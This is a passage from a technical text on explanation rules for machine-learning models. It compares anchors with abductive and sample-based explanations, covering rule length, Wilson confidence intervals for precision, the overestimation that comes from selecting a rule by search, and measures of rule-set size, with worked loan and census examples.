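The type of model can affect rule length far more than the threshold does. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, select rules from a model's own decision trees with answer set programming, in which the user writes the requirements as logical rules and a solver searches for solutions that meet them. They compared their rules with anchors at τ = 0.95 for three kinds of model: a single decision tree, a random forest (many trees that vote) and LightGBM (trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). The anchors method ran out of memory on one of the 14 datasets. On the other 13, the average anchor had 2.2 conditions for decision trees, 2.7 for random forests and 43.9 for LightGBM. The table shows six of these datasets.

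| Dataset | Conditions: decision tree | Conditions: random forest | Conditions: LightGBM | Coverage: decision tree | Coverage: random forest | Coverage: LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 3.31 | 3.07 | 93.60 | 26% | 36% | 1% |
| Rearrest (compas) | 3.64 | 2.88 | 21.82 | 10% | 12% | 1% |
| German credit | 3.08 | 4.83 | 51.96 | 27% | 7% | 1% |
| Taiwanese credit | 2.07 | 1.57 | 141.96 | 52% | 61% | 1% |
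| Voting | 1.22 | 2.23 | 14.78 | 50% | 42% | 5% |
| Autism | 1.55 | 2.45 | 1.55 | 11% | 8% | 11% |

A rule with 94 conditions is too long to be much of an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues worked with 12 features in their version of the income data, so a rule can have 94 conditions only if single categories or cut-offs count as separate conditions, and the search must have fixed a great many of them. The coverage figures also suggest this. Takemura and Inoue drew 100 inputs in each round of testing to estimate their measures, so coverage of 1% is a single input, which could be the one being explained. The 100% precision they report for most of these rules would then be automatic, as it is for a rule that lists every feature.

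The precision guarantee may have forced Anchors to produce more specific rules, as Takemura and Inoue suggest, but it can't be the whole reason. Their own method has no precision threshold and still found short, precise rules for some of the same models. On the Taiwanese credit data, its rules for LightGBM averaged four conditions, 98% precision and 34% coverage, while the anchors averaged 142 conditions. On three more datasets with long anchors (heart disease, ionosphere and voting), its rules had between two and four conditions and a precision of at least 96%. Short rules near or above the threshold evidently existed, at least when measured on real data. Either the search missed them or they fell below the threshold on the altered inputs that Anchors uses. The threshold may well have led to longer rules on other datasets, such as income, where the short rules had a precision of only 87%.

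Requiring exact guarantees makes rules even longer and lowers their coverage further. Takemura and Inoue computed rules meant to hold whatever the other features are. For the random forest on income data, these rules had an average of 18.8 conditions, compared with 3.1 for anchors, and their coverage was 3%, compared with 36%.

### A prediction near the decision boundary

An anchor can also be long because the input it explains lies close to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one prediction to the other. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023), which uses anchors to explain an astrophysics classifier, lists long rules and very low coverage near the boundary among the method's drawbacks.

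The man from the census data with a predicted probability of 0.57 is such a case. The rule for him has nine conditions: he lives in the United States, has low capital losses, is white, is a husband, is married, is between 29 and 37, is male, finished his education at high school and has a blue-collar job. The rule leaves out only his type of employer, capital gains and working hours.

Three of the nine conditions are that the person is a husband, male and married, and the last two add almost nothing for a reader. The search may have needed them because it copies the features outside the rule from another person's row. If the rule fixes only "husband", the altered record can describe an unmarried female husband, and the model's response to it is hard to predict. Fixing sex and marital status as well prevents such records.

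The long rule is accurate, and it may suit an auditor who wants to know exactly which combination of facts is enough for the prediction. For most readers, checking nine conditions is a lot of work for a rule that will rarely apply to anyone else.

Lowering τ helps when a short rule's precision is just below the threshold, as with the 94% rule in the loan example. It is less likely to help when almost any change to the input flips the prediction. Readers should see the precision the rule achieved, since a rule accepted at 0.80 looks the same as one accepted at 0.95.

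Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation, which gives a weight for each feature, may be preferable here, though they warn that users may still apply it to the wrong people. A contrastive explanation, which gives a change that would reverse the prediction, also suits these cases well because the decision boundary is so close. In an example from State and colleagues, a decision tree places a 61-year-old man in the lower income group but would place him in the higher group if his capital gain rose to just over $5,095.

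The remaining option is to report that the search found no short rule. This wording is safer than "no short rule exists", because a search that adds one condition at a time can miss a good combination. For a person near the decision boundary, the most useful answer is probably the model's score, a note that the search found no short rule, and the smallest change that would reverse the outcome.

### How far a sample can be trusted

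Even a rule that passes the threshold may owe its score to luck. If the model approves 147 of the 150 sampled applicants who satisfy a rule, the observed precision is 98%, but another 150 applicants might give 95% or 99%. A Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true precision. With *k* correct out of *n* and p̂ = *k*/*n*, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

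where *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. If one drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

| Correct | Observed precision | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 75.8% to 83.6% |
| 235 of 250 | 94% | 90.3% to 96.3% |
| 147 of 150 | 98% | 94.3% to 99.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 43.8% to 100% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
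| 73 of 73 | 100% | 95.0% to 100% |

The three-condition loan rule has an observed precision of 98%, but its lower limit is just short of 95%. A perfect record on 30 inputs is weaker evidence, with a lower limit near 89%. For a rule with no exceptions, the lower limit is *n*/(*n* + *z*²), which reaches 95% at *n* = 73. A rule with one exception needs 110 inputs to reach 95%, and a rule with three needs 173.

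The number of inputs needed grows quickly as a rule's true precision approaches the threshold. A rule that is right 98% of the time needs about 203 inputs before its lower limit typically reaches 95%, while one that is right 96% of the time needs about 1,825.

Ranking two rules by the lower limits of these intervals can reverse their order. Suppose a five-condition rule is right on 30 of 30 inputs and a shorter version is right on 98 of 100. The longer rule has the higher observed precision, but its lower limit is 88.6%, compared with 93.0% for the shorter one. This is a good reason to prefer the shorter version if the rule needs to stay precise on new inputs.

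### Why long rules suffer most on a fixed dataset

Each added condition leaves fewer rows on which to test the rule. If each condition halves the group, a five-condition rule covers about 31 of 1,000 rows. Even if the model gives the stated output on all 31, the lower limit is only 89%. To reach a lower limit of 95%, a rule must cover at least 73 rows, even with no errors. If the checker holds back only 200 rows for testing, that is 36.5% of them, and most of the anchors in the experiments above cover a smaller share.

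Anchors avoids this shortage by generating as many altered inputs as a rule needs, though a long rule may require more model calls.

Sampling on demand has limits. When the program fills in the unfixed features from a file of 500 people, it can make at most 500 different altered inputs per rule, and retesting one adds no information if the model always gives the same answer. The interval also covers only sampling error. It describes how precise the rule would be on more altered inputs made in the same way, and these may differ a good deal from the people to whom a reader will apply the rule.

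### Why the best-scoring candidate scores too high

A Wilson interval assumes that the rule was chosen before anyone looked at the sample, but a search scores many candidates on the sample and keeps the best. Suppose a search compares 100 rules, each with a true precision of 90% and each tested on its own 30 rows. Each rule has a 4.2% chance of being right on all 30 rows, and the chance that at least one rule does this is 98.7%. The search will therefore almost always report a rule with 100% precision, even though that rule's true precision is 90%.

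More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 300 rows per candidate, the best of the 100 would still score around 94% on average. Anchors partly accounts for this, because the bounds in its sampling procedure widen with the number of candidates. A program that picks whichever candidate scores highest on a data file makes no such adjustment.

*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) examines this problem in rules extracted from random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Obregon set out to improve RuleCOSI+, an older method that merges and shortens the rules in a model's trees and labels each final rule with its precision on the training data. He tested the old and new methods on 23 datasets. Excluding the default rule that covers all remaining cases, 72.6% of the RuleCOSI+ rules for random forests and 71.5% of those for boosted trees had a stated probability of exactly 1.0.

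This did not hold on new data. Among rules that applied to one to nine held-out cases, the stated probability exceeded the observed precision by an average of 19 percentage points for random forests and 21 for boosted trees. The gap narrowed as the number of cases grew. Obregon counts a rule as correct when it matches the recorded class, so his figures also reflect how well the rules fit the actual outcomes. Precision can be overstated in the same way when rules are compared with a model's output. Obregon links the overstatement to Jensen and Cohen's 2000 finding that the highest score among many candidates tends to exceed that candidate's true quality, but he notes that his experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

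His remedy, RCProb, moderates extreme estimates. It first adds imaginary cases to each rule's count, up to five but never more than the number of real cases, and divides them between the classes in the proportions that the original model gives for that region. If a rule is right on all three of its cases and the original model gives the class a probability of 80%, the estimate becomes (3 + 2.4)/(3 + 3), or 90%. RCProb then averages this with an estimate built from the individual conditions, giving the second estimate more weight as the rule's support grows. For rules with one to nine held-out cases, the gap shrank to about 13 points for both types of model.

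One of Obregon's examples uses records of 90 patients who had warts frozen off. Two methods, RuleCOSI+ and RCProb, both produced the rule that treatment succeeds if it comes within about eight months and the patient is 50 or younger. Treatment succeeded for all 33 training patients who met these two conditions, so RuleCOSI+ gave the rule 100%, while RCProb gave it 95.6%. The rule was right for six of the seven held-out patients it applied to. Seven patients are far too few to settle which figure is better, since the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 97%.

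In the same example, the second rule from RuleCOSI+ predicted failure for patients who were treated later, were older than 16.5 and had a wart area above 25 square millimetres. It was right for all 22 training patients it covered and for six of eight held-out patients. RCProb's version dropped the condition on area and was right for 30 of 33 training patients (90.9%) and eight of ten held-out patients. The area condition raised precision by nine points on the training data, with no visible gain on held-out patients, though again the numbers are small.

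Better probability estimates can come with longer rules. For random forests, RCProb cut the typical number of rules by 38.7% but made the average rule 17.3% longer. Recalibrating the probabilities of the older method, RuleCOSI+, on reserved data also works well. In a separate test on six datasets, Obregon used this approach for random forests and reduced log-loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily, from 1.14 to 0.29. RCProb reached 0.25 without reserving any data for recalibration.

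### Precision depends on the inputs used to measure it

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines an anchor's precision relative to a distribution of inputs, so the same rule can have a different precision in another population. The loan model approves 94% of high-income applicants without a past default and about 56.7% of those with one. If another bank differs only in the share of its high-income applicants who have a past default, the precision of each rule is as follows.

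| High earners with a past default | Precision of "high income" | Precision of "high income, no past default" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.3% | 94% |
| 37.5% (the original pool) | 80.0% | 94% |
| 50% | 75.3% | 94% |

The one-condition rule passes a threshold of 0.90 at the bank with few defaulters but fails even at 0.80 at the bank with many. This difference doesn't affect the two-condition rule because it excludes people with a past default. An extra condition can therefore be worth keeping if readers will apply the rule to populations that differ in the feature it tests.

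In images, the choice of perturbation can change the length of the rule. In *GANchors*, David, Keane and Noh (2019) explained a handwritten-digit classifier that was 99% accurate. They divided each image into 15 segments and looked for the segments that were enough to determine the prediction. The original method fills in the rest of the picture with parts of another image. Theirs completes the digit plausibly with a generative adversarial network, a neural network trained to produce realistic images. They ran each method three times on one image of each digit.

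| Way of filling in the image | Segments in the anchor | Precision | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of random images | 4.2 | 98.2% | 0.08 minutes |
| Generated digits, fastest version | 1.63 | 99.3% | 1.62 minutes |

The anchors became less than half as long and slightly more precise, although the classifier did not change. This is probably because part of a digit limits what the whole digit can be. If the fixed segment contains a curve that appears only in a handwritten 2, the network completes it as a 2 every time, and the classifier keeps predicting "2".

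David and colleagues concede that this weakens the explanation, because the segment in the anchor may only be correlated with the pixels the classifier relies on. The original method has the opposite weakness, since it tests the classifier on jumbled images that would never occur in use. The shorter anchor shows which fragment is enough for the prediction among realistic digits, while the longer one shows which segments keep the prediction the same when the rest of the image is nonsense. Lengths obtained with different perturbations therefore measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly.

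### Where the intervals are cut

When a program groups numbers into intervals before it searches for a rule, the interval boundaries affect both the rule's precision and its length. Suppose a model approves only applicants who earn more than $52,000, and approves all of them. Of 1,000 applicants, 250 earn between $50,000 and $70,000, spread evenly, and the program treats this range as one interval. The model refuses the 25 who earn less than $52,000, so the rule "approve if income is between $50,000 and $70,000" has a precision of 90%.

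A search with a threshold of 0.95 would then start adding conditions. None of them can reliably raise precision, because the model uses only income. If the other features are unrelated to income, precision stays near 90% however long the rule gets. Moving the lower boundary to $52,000 gives a one-condition rule with 100% precision and 22.5% coverage. The extra conditions in the long rule would result from the intervals and would mislead the reader about the model.

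Finer intervals raise precision for inputs far from the boundary but can lower it for those close to it. If the program splits the range at $60,000, applicants in the upper half get a rule with 100% precision. In the lower half, the same 25 refusals now fall among 125 applicants, so precision drops to 80%.

Cut-offs that come from data also change when the data change. State and colleagues split the census data into two halves and trained a decision tree on each with the same settings. For the same person, both trees produced a rule with three conditions, on capital gain, education and age. The cut-offs for education and age were identical, but the limit on capital gain was $5,095.50 in one rule and $5,119 in the other. The last few dollars of such a limit aren't meaningful, and a rounded figure may be easier to use if it passes the same checks.

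### Checking a rule before using it

A short procedure covers most of these problems:

1. Write down the rule, the version of the model, the boundaries of the intervals and the required precision before looking at any test results.
2. Collect inputs that the search didn't use, from the population to which readers will apply the rule.
3. Run the model on them and count how many satisfy the rule (*n*) and how many of those receive the stated output (*k*). Compare with the model's outputs, not with true outcomes.
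4. Compute the lower Wilson limit. For a required precision of 95%, *n* must be at least 73 even if there are no exceptions.
5. If too few real inputs satisfy the rule, generate altered ones that do, and report that result separately with a description of how the program altered them.
6. Move numerical cut-offs slightly and see whether precision changes sharply. If this leads to a different rule, check the new rule on fresh inputs.
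7. Show the reader the coverage, *k*, *n* and the lower limit along with the rule.

Confirming the three-condition loan rule at 95% precision takes 203 covered applicants, or about 1,350 new applications, because the rule covers only 15% of them. Confirming the two-condition rule at 90% takes about 217 covered applicants, or about 870 applications. With 1,000 new applications, a bank could expect to confirm the shorter rule at 90% but not the longer one at 95%.

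## Removing conditions from a rule that is always right

Anchors builds a rule by adding conditions. Another approach is to start with a condition on every feature of the input, so that the rule has no exceptions, and remove as many conditions as possible without introducing an exception. Sampling can't prove that a rule has no exceptions unless it tests every input the rule covers, so methods that guarantee a rule without exceptions usually analyze how the model computes its output.

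### Abductive explanations

Write *v* for the explained input and *x* for any possible input. A set of features *S* guarantees the output if

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

In words, any input that agrees with *v* on the features in *S* gets the same output as *v*, whatever its other features are. An abductive explanation is a set that has this guarantee but loses it if any feature is removed. Some researchers call it a prime-implicant explanation or a sufficient reason. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a rule with one condition for each feature in *S*. These conditions fix exact values, such as an income of $41,250, so the rule can be very narrow unless the values are grouped first. For decision trees, the conditions can instead use the ranges that the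 tree tests.

A simple algorithm finds an abductive explanation by deletion:

1. Start with all the features of the input.
2. Pick a feature and check whether the others still guarantee the output without it.
3. If they do, delete the feature. If they don't, keep it.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

One pass through the features is enough. If removing a feature breaks the guarantee now, removing it later would also break the guarantee, because the rule would have fewer other features left.

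The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries to remove conditions. Suppose a model approves anyone with a guarantor, and also anyone who has a high income, no past default and two years in the job. An applicant meets all four conditions. If the algorithm considers the guarantor first, it deletes that condition, because the other three guarantee approval without it, and must then keep those three. If it considers the guarantor last, it deletes the other three and leaves only "has a guarantor". Both results are abductive explanations, since neither contains a condition that can be dropped, but one is three times as long as the other.

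Deleting conditions until no more can be removed therefore may not give the shortest rule, but a sensible order helps. Izza and colleagues first consider the features whose removal lowers precision the least. In preliminary tests on one type of model, a fixed order gave longer explanations.

### Allowing a few exceptions

An exact guarantee can require many conditions just to exclude a few rare exceptions. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study sets of features that determine the output with a given probability. Such a set is δ-relevant if

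$$\Pr_x\big(f(x) = f(v) \;\mid\; x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \ge \delta$$

The left-hand side is the rule's precision, and δ is the precision threshold. (In Anchors, δ stood for the allowed chance of error.) Setting δ to 100% restores the exact guarantee. An anchor is like a δ-relevant set, except that its precision is estimated from samples instead of calculated.

Take a model with nine yes/no features that outputs 1 when at least five are true. Suppose all 512 possible inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain has all nine features true. The features are interchangeable, so only the number of conditions matters.

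| Conditions | Inputs that satisfy the rule | Exceptions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 256 | 50% |
| 1 | 256 | 93 | 63.7% |
| 2 | 128 | 29 | 77.3% |
| 3 | 64 | 7 | 89.1% |
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 96.9% |
| 5 | 16 | 0 | 100% |

The rule needs five conditions to always be right. With four, it is wrong only on the input whose other five features are all false. A precision threshold of 95% therefore allows removing one condition, and a threshold of 85% allows removing two. Each condition removed also doubles the number of inputs the rule covers.

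Any five of the nine features form an abductive explanation, so there are 126 explanations of the same length. A reader who sees only one of them could easily conclude that the other four features don't matter.

### Why deletion can stop too early

Adding a condition to a rule with an exact guarantee can't introduce exceptions, because the longer rule covers only inputs that the original already covered. If the guarantee is only a precision threshold below 100%, an added condition can lower precision, as "rents" did in the loan table. Removing one condition may therefore take a rule below the threshold, while removing two would bring it back above.

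Suppose a model looks only at the region where an applicant lives and the region where they work. There are ten regions, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. The model refuses people who have exactly one of the two in the north and approves everyone else. For an applicant who lives and works in the north, the possible rules are:

| Rule for approval | Precision |
|---|---|
| lives in the north, works in the north | 100% |
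| lives in the north | 10% |
| works in the north | 10% |
| no conditions | 82% |

With a precision threshold of 80%, deletion keeps both conditions because removing either one lowers precision to 10%. The rule with no conditions would also have met the threshold, but deletion never reaches it.

Izza and colleagues call a rule locally minimal if no single condition can be removed, and subset-minimal if no set of one or more conditions can be removed. The two are the same when the rule must always be right. When the required precision is lower, deleting conditions one at a time only ensures that the rule is locally minimal, and checking every set takes more computation. Even a subset-minimal rule may be longer than another rule built from different features.

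### How hard it is to find the shortest rule

One difficulty is that a model with 50 yes/no features has about 10¹⁵ possible sets to choose from. Another is that calculating the precision of even one short rule can mean counting outputs over a similar number of inputs.

A proof by Wäldchen and colleagues implies that, in the worst case, there is probably no good way to avoid this. They studied models written as Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates and can be seen as a special case of neural networks. Deciding whether a circuit has a δ-relevant set of at most *k* features is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, so it is as hard as any problem in that class. The NP part corresponds to choosing the set and the PP part to the counting. A companion paper, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), states the result for uniform inputs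 and any δ of at least 50% but less than 100%.

Accepting a rule that is only roughly the shortest doesn't help in the worst case. With *d* features, listing all of them gives a rule at most *d* times as long as the shortest non-empty one. Wäldchen and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of *d*^(1−α), for any α above zero, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A fast method therefore can't guarantee a much better result than listing every feature. Sampling can replace the counting if rules with precision just above δ need not be distinguished from those just below it, but the limit on approximation still applies.

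According to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), finding a short rule remains hard for random forests and neural networks even at a precision threshold of 100%. One has to identify a small set of features and show that no combination of the others changes the output. The paper also notes that Anchors avoids this problem by giving no guarantee about the length of its rules.

These results are for the hardest possible models, so little can be inferred from them about a typical one. They also concern finding the shortest rule, while deletion only has to produce a rule from which no single condition can be removed without making it sometimes wrong. Deletion is fast whenever the precision of a given rule is easy to calculate.

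### Decision trees

For a decision tree, precision is easy to calculate because every input follows exactly one path. The number of inputs that follow a path is the product of the numbers of values each feature can still take. The precision is the sum of these counts over the paths that lead to the stated output, divided by their sum over all paths.

In an example from Izza and colleagues, a tree has three features with four, four and two possible values, giving 32 possible inputs. Fixing the third feature leaves 16 inputs. Of these, 15 follow one of three paths to the stated output (3, 3 and 9 inputs), and one follows a path to the other output. Precision is therefore 15/16, or 93.75%, so one condition is enough at a threshold of 93%, while a rule that is always right needs two.

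The method was tested on trees up to 16 levels deep, explaining up to 500 inputs per dataset. All possible inputs counted as equally likely, so Anchors also received uniformly sampled data to make the comparison fair. The table gives the average number of conditions.

| Dataset | Path in the tree | Exact rule | δ = 95% | δ = 90% | Precision at δ = 95% | Anchors | Precision of anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
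| Income (adult) | 10.7 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 98.6% | 10.0 | 93.7% |
| Skin disease (dermatology) | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 99.7% | 13.1 | 87.2% |
| Chess endgames (kr-vs-kp) | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 98.1% | 3.6 | 97.3% |
| Letter recognition | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 99.5% | 13.7 | 66.3% |
| Soybean disease | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 99.8% | 19.2 | 75.0% |
| Spam (spambase) | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 96.5% | 28.0 | 65.3% |
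| Texture | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 99.4% | 17.5 | 31.6% |

Even the exact rules are shorter than the paths, so a path through a tree usually contains conditions that its prediction doesn't need. How much a lower threshold shortens the rule depends heavily on the data. A threshold of 95% halves the rule's length for spam but removes only a fifth of a condition on average for letters, so for letters a reader might as well have the exact rule.

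Deletion worked almost as well as an exhaustive search. Izza and colleagues also used a constraint solver to find the shortest rule that meets each threshold, and its rules were on average at most 0.2 conditions shorter than those from deletion. At least 96% of the rules from deletion were subset-minimal on every dataset. Deletion took at most about a hundredth of a second per rule, while the solver averaged up to 18 seconds on the largest tree. Deletion can stop too early, but this seems to be rare in trees like these.

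Izza and colleagues conclude that Anchors can't provide rules that are both short and precise. The chess data don't fit this conclusion, since anchors there average 3.6 conditions and 97.3% precision. The shortest rules that reach 95% precision average 3.9 conditions, so some of the anchors probably fall below 95%. On most of the other datasets, the gap is large and hard to attribute to the choice of inputs, because Anchors also used uniform data. Anchors also took an average of 835 seconds per rule on the spam data.

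### Naive Bayes and decision diagrams

A naive Bayes classifier with two possible outputs adds up a score for each feature and predicts one output if the total is above zero. In an example from Izza and colleagues, the classifier predicts whether a listener is young from whether they like each of five radio stations. One listener likes stations 1 and 5 and dislikes the other three, which gives a total of 9.25, so the classifier predicts "young". Reversing the answer for one station lowers the total as follows.

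| Station | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in the total | 6.43 | 6.43 | 5.90 | 3.23 | 2.49 |

A rule guarantees the output only if the answers it leaves out cannot lower the total by 9.25 or more. Stations 3 and 4 together can lower it by at most 5.72, so fixing stations 1, 2 and 5 gives an exact rule. For this kind of model, fixing the features with the largest drops first always gives the shortest exact rule, and sorting the features takes very little time.

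With a threshold of 85%, deletion then shortens the rule:

1. Without station 1, the prediction stays the same in six of the eight combinations of the unfixed answers. Precision is 75%, so station 1 stays.
2. Without station 2, only reversing all three unfixed answers changes the prediction. Precision is 7/8, or 87.5%, so station 2 goes.
3. With station 5 removed as well, precision falls to 9/16, or 56%, so station 5 stays.

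The final rule has two conditions, that the listener likes station 1 and that the listener likes station 5. With more features, listing every combination would take too long, so the program scales the scores, rounds them to whole numbers, and counts how many combinations give each total. The time this takes grows with the size of the whole numbers.

Izza and colleagues tested this on ten datasets and shortened only the rules above a target length. With a target of seven conditions and a threshold of 95%, the average rule for a mushroom dataset shrank from 10.7 conditions to 5.1, with a precision of 96.5%. Average run times stayed under two seconds. On one chess dataset, exact rules averaged 12.1 conditions, and even at a threshold of 90%, more than a third of the rules still had more than seven. The average length at that threshold was 4.9, which on its own would suggest that the rules were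 short.

They also tried decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees whose branches can merge. On a lending dataset with nine features, the average rule had 7.9 conditions at 100% precision, 7.8 at 95% and 7.4 at 90%. For that model, almost every feature matters to almost every prediction, and allowing one exception in ten hardly shortens the rule.

### A guarantee over a sample

A sample-based abductive explanation is defined like an exact one, except that the rule must hold for every input in a fixed sample rather than every possible input. Finding one requires only the model's outputs on that sample, so it can be done even when the model is a black box.

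The search works with differences. For every sampled input with another output, one lists the features on which it differs from the explained input. The rule must contain at least one feature from each list, since otherwise that input would satisfy the rule and be an exception. Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations*, give an example with five yes/no features, A to E, and nine sampled inputs. The explained input has all five features true, and six of the others have a different output. Their lists are:

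| Sampled input | Features that differ |
|---|---|
| 1 | D, E |
| 2 | A |
| 3 | C |
| 4 | A, E |
| 5 | B, D |
| 6 | B, D, E |

Inputs 2 and 3 make A and C necessary. Adding D handles the remaining inputs, so the shortest rule has the three conditions A, C and D.

Finding the shortest rule this way is still hard when there are many features, so Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues propose a faster method, CovAXp. It favors features that appear in many of the remaining lists and on which inputs with the same output tend to agree. It rejects a feature if adding it would make an earlier one unnecessary, and it backtracks when it gets stuck. In the example, it starts with E. Adding A, C and D would then make E unnecessary, so it ends with A, B, C and E. No condition can be removed from that rule, but it has one more condition than the shortest rule.

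They tested CovAXp on ten random forest predictions from each of 35 datasets, using samples of up to 10,000 training rows. They compared it with a solver that finds the shortest rule, two other sample-based methods (FastAXp and GreedyCF), and Anchors. The averages cover 322 of the 350 predictions, because Anchors or GreedyCF ran out of time or memory on the rest.

| Method | Mean conditions | Longest rule | Mean time | Inputs with another output that the rule excludes | Inputs with the same output that the rule covers |
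|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest rule (solver) | 2.36 | 6 | 1.36 s | 100% | 10% |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 7 | 0.11 s | 100% | 13% |
| FastAXp | 3.44 | 11 | 0.15 s | 100% | 5% |
| GreedyCF | 4.54 | 33 | 19.6 s | 100% | 8% |
| Anchors | 4.16 | 54 | 62.0 s | 96% | 26% |

CovAXp's rules came within 0.12 conditions of the optimum on average, in less than a tenth of the time, and were longer than the shortest rule for only 36 of the 350 predictions. Anchors' rules covered twice as many inputs with the same output but had some exceptions. The better choice depends on whether the reader needs a rule that applies often or one that never failed in the sample.

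CovAXp can also accept exceptions, but its setting is the share of inputs with another output that the rule must exclude, not the rule's precision. With this share at 96%, CovAXp gave shorter rules than Anchors on 30 of 34 datasets. In the loan example, "high income, no past default" excludes 485 of the 500 refused applicants, or 97%, and has a precision of 94%. The share excluded and the precision can differ much more when the stated output is rare. If a model approved only 20 of 1,000 applicants, a rule that excluded 96% of the refusals would still cover about 39 of them. Even if it also covered all 20 approvals, its precision would be only 34%.

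A rule that is always right on the sample can still be wrong on other inputs. In the five-feature example, four possible inputs satisfy the rule with A, C and D, and the sample contains two of them. The model could give a different output on the other two, which would make the rule's precision over all four 50%.

A larger sample can lengthen the shortest rule but can't shorten it, since each new input with a different output may add a list that the rule has to satisfy. The optimum of 2.36 is therefore the shortest length for those samples. A guarantee over all possible inputs would need at least as many conditions and probably more. As with any rule chosen by a search, the remedy is to test it on inputs the search didn't use.

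### When an exact guarantee is worth having

The best argument for an exact rule is that it holds in every population. The precision of "high income" changed from bank to bank with the share of past defaulters. A rule with no possible exceptions has a precision of 100% wherever it applies, so nobody has to choose and defend a perturbation distribution.

Izza and colleagues also argue that a rule satisfied by both approved and refused applicants offers no insight into why one of them was approved, and that explanations without guarantees shouldn't be used in high-risk settings. This seems too strong, because their own rules at δ = 95% can also cover both approved and refused applicants. Those rules have a real advantage over anchors, since their share of exceptions is calculated rather than estimated, but it is smaller than this argument suggests.

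The obvious objection to exact rules is their length. Those that Takemura and Inoue computed for a random forest were much longer than the anchors. Some of the length comes from conditions that an exact rule may need only to exclude impossible inputs, such as an unmarried husband. Izza and colleagues mention recent work that restricts the guarantee to inputs satisfying known constraints, which should remove some of these conditions.

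Izza and colleagues acknowledge that exact guarantees take too much computation for some widely used models, including neural networks. State and colleagues add that a sufficient reason isn't defined for an incomplete record, because different ways of filling in the missing values may lead to different predictions.

Accepting a few exceptions shortens the rule, but its precision then depends again on which inputs are counted. Izza and colleagues assume that features are independent and that all their values are equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) allows any distribution in its definition, but someone still has to choose one. In the nine-feature example, this choice changes the length of the rule even when the model, the input and the 95% threshold stay the same. If each feature is true for 50% of inputs, the rule needs four conditions.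 If each is true for 70%, two conditions are enough, with a precision of 97.1%. If each is true for 30%, four conditions give a precision of only 83.2%, so the rule needs all five.

For a decision tree or a naive Bayes model, it takes little computation to find both the exact rule and a shorter one with 95% precision, and to compare them. If their lengths differ by only a fraction of a condition, as with the letter data, the exact rule is the better choice. If the shorter rule is half as long, as with spam, the choice depends on how serious an exception would be. A bank that promises approval to everyone who meets its published conditions needs the exact rule, because with a 95% rule it might have to break its promise to one in 20 of those applicants. A customer who only wants a rough idea of what the model's decision depends on is probably better off with the shorter rule.

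## Limiting the size of a set of rules

One explanation rule covers only part of what a model does, so describing the whole model takes several rules and usually a default output for inputs that satisfy none of them. For the loan model, a small set might have two rules for approval, "high income AND no past default" and "has a guarantor", with refusal as the default output. The set's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the model.

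High fidelity is easy to reach if the set of rules can be any size. A program can match the model on a whole sample by writing a separate rule for each input, with all of that input's features as conditions. The resulting set would be too long for anyone to read, so methods for building rule sets also limit the size of the set.

### Ways to measure size

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define the complexity of an explanation as the mental effort it takes to understand, but they note that the formulas researchers use for it measure various kinds of size. These measures can rank the same sets of rules differently. For example, a set of two rules with six conditions each is smaller than a set of six rules with two conditions each if size is the number of rules, but larger if size is the number of conditions per rule.

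| Measure | Two rules of six conditions | Six rules of two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Total conditions | 12 | 12 |
| Number of rules | 2 | 6 |
| Rules plus conditions | 14 | 18 |
| Longest rule | 6 | 2 |
| Average length | 6 | 2 |

The two sets have the same total number of conditions. The set of two long rules is smaller if we count rules, or rules and conditions together, but the set of six short rules is smaller if we measure the longest rule or the average rule length.

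When a measure combines rules and conditions, their relative weights can change which set counts as smaller. If a rule counts as much as a condition, five rules of two conditions each score 15, and the two long rules are smaller with 14. If a rule counts half as much as a condition, the five short rules are smaller, with 12.5 against 13.

Average rule length can also improve while the set grows. Adding two one-condition rules to the two long ones lowers the average from 6 conditions to 3.5, but the reader now has four rules and 14 conditions to read.

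### Caps and penalties

The simplest limit is a hard cap on the number of rules, the length of each rule or the depth of a decision tree. A cap on depth limits both the number of rules and their length. A tree with three levels of yes/no tests has at most eight paths of three conditions, while one with 12 levels can have 4,096 paths of 12 conditions.

A penalty instead adds a term for size to the number of errors, so a larger set is preferred only if it removes enough errors to offset its larger penalty. In the loan example, suppose ten of the 40 applicants with a guarantor have a high income and no past default, and the other 30 don't have a high income. As with Koriche and colleagues' solver, an error is any disagreement with the model, and refusal is the default decision.

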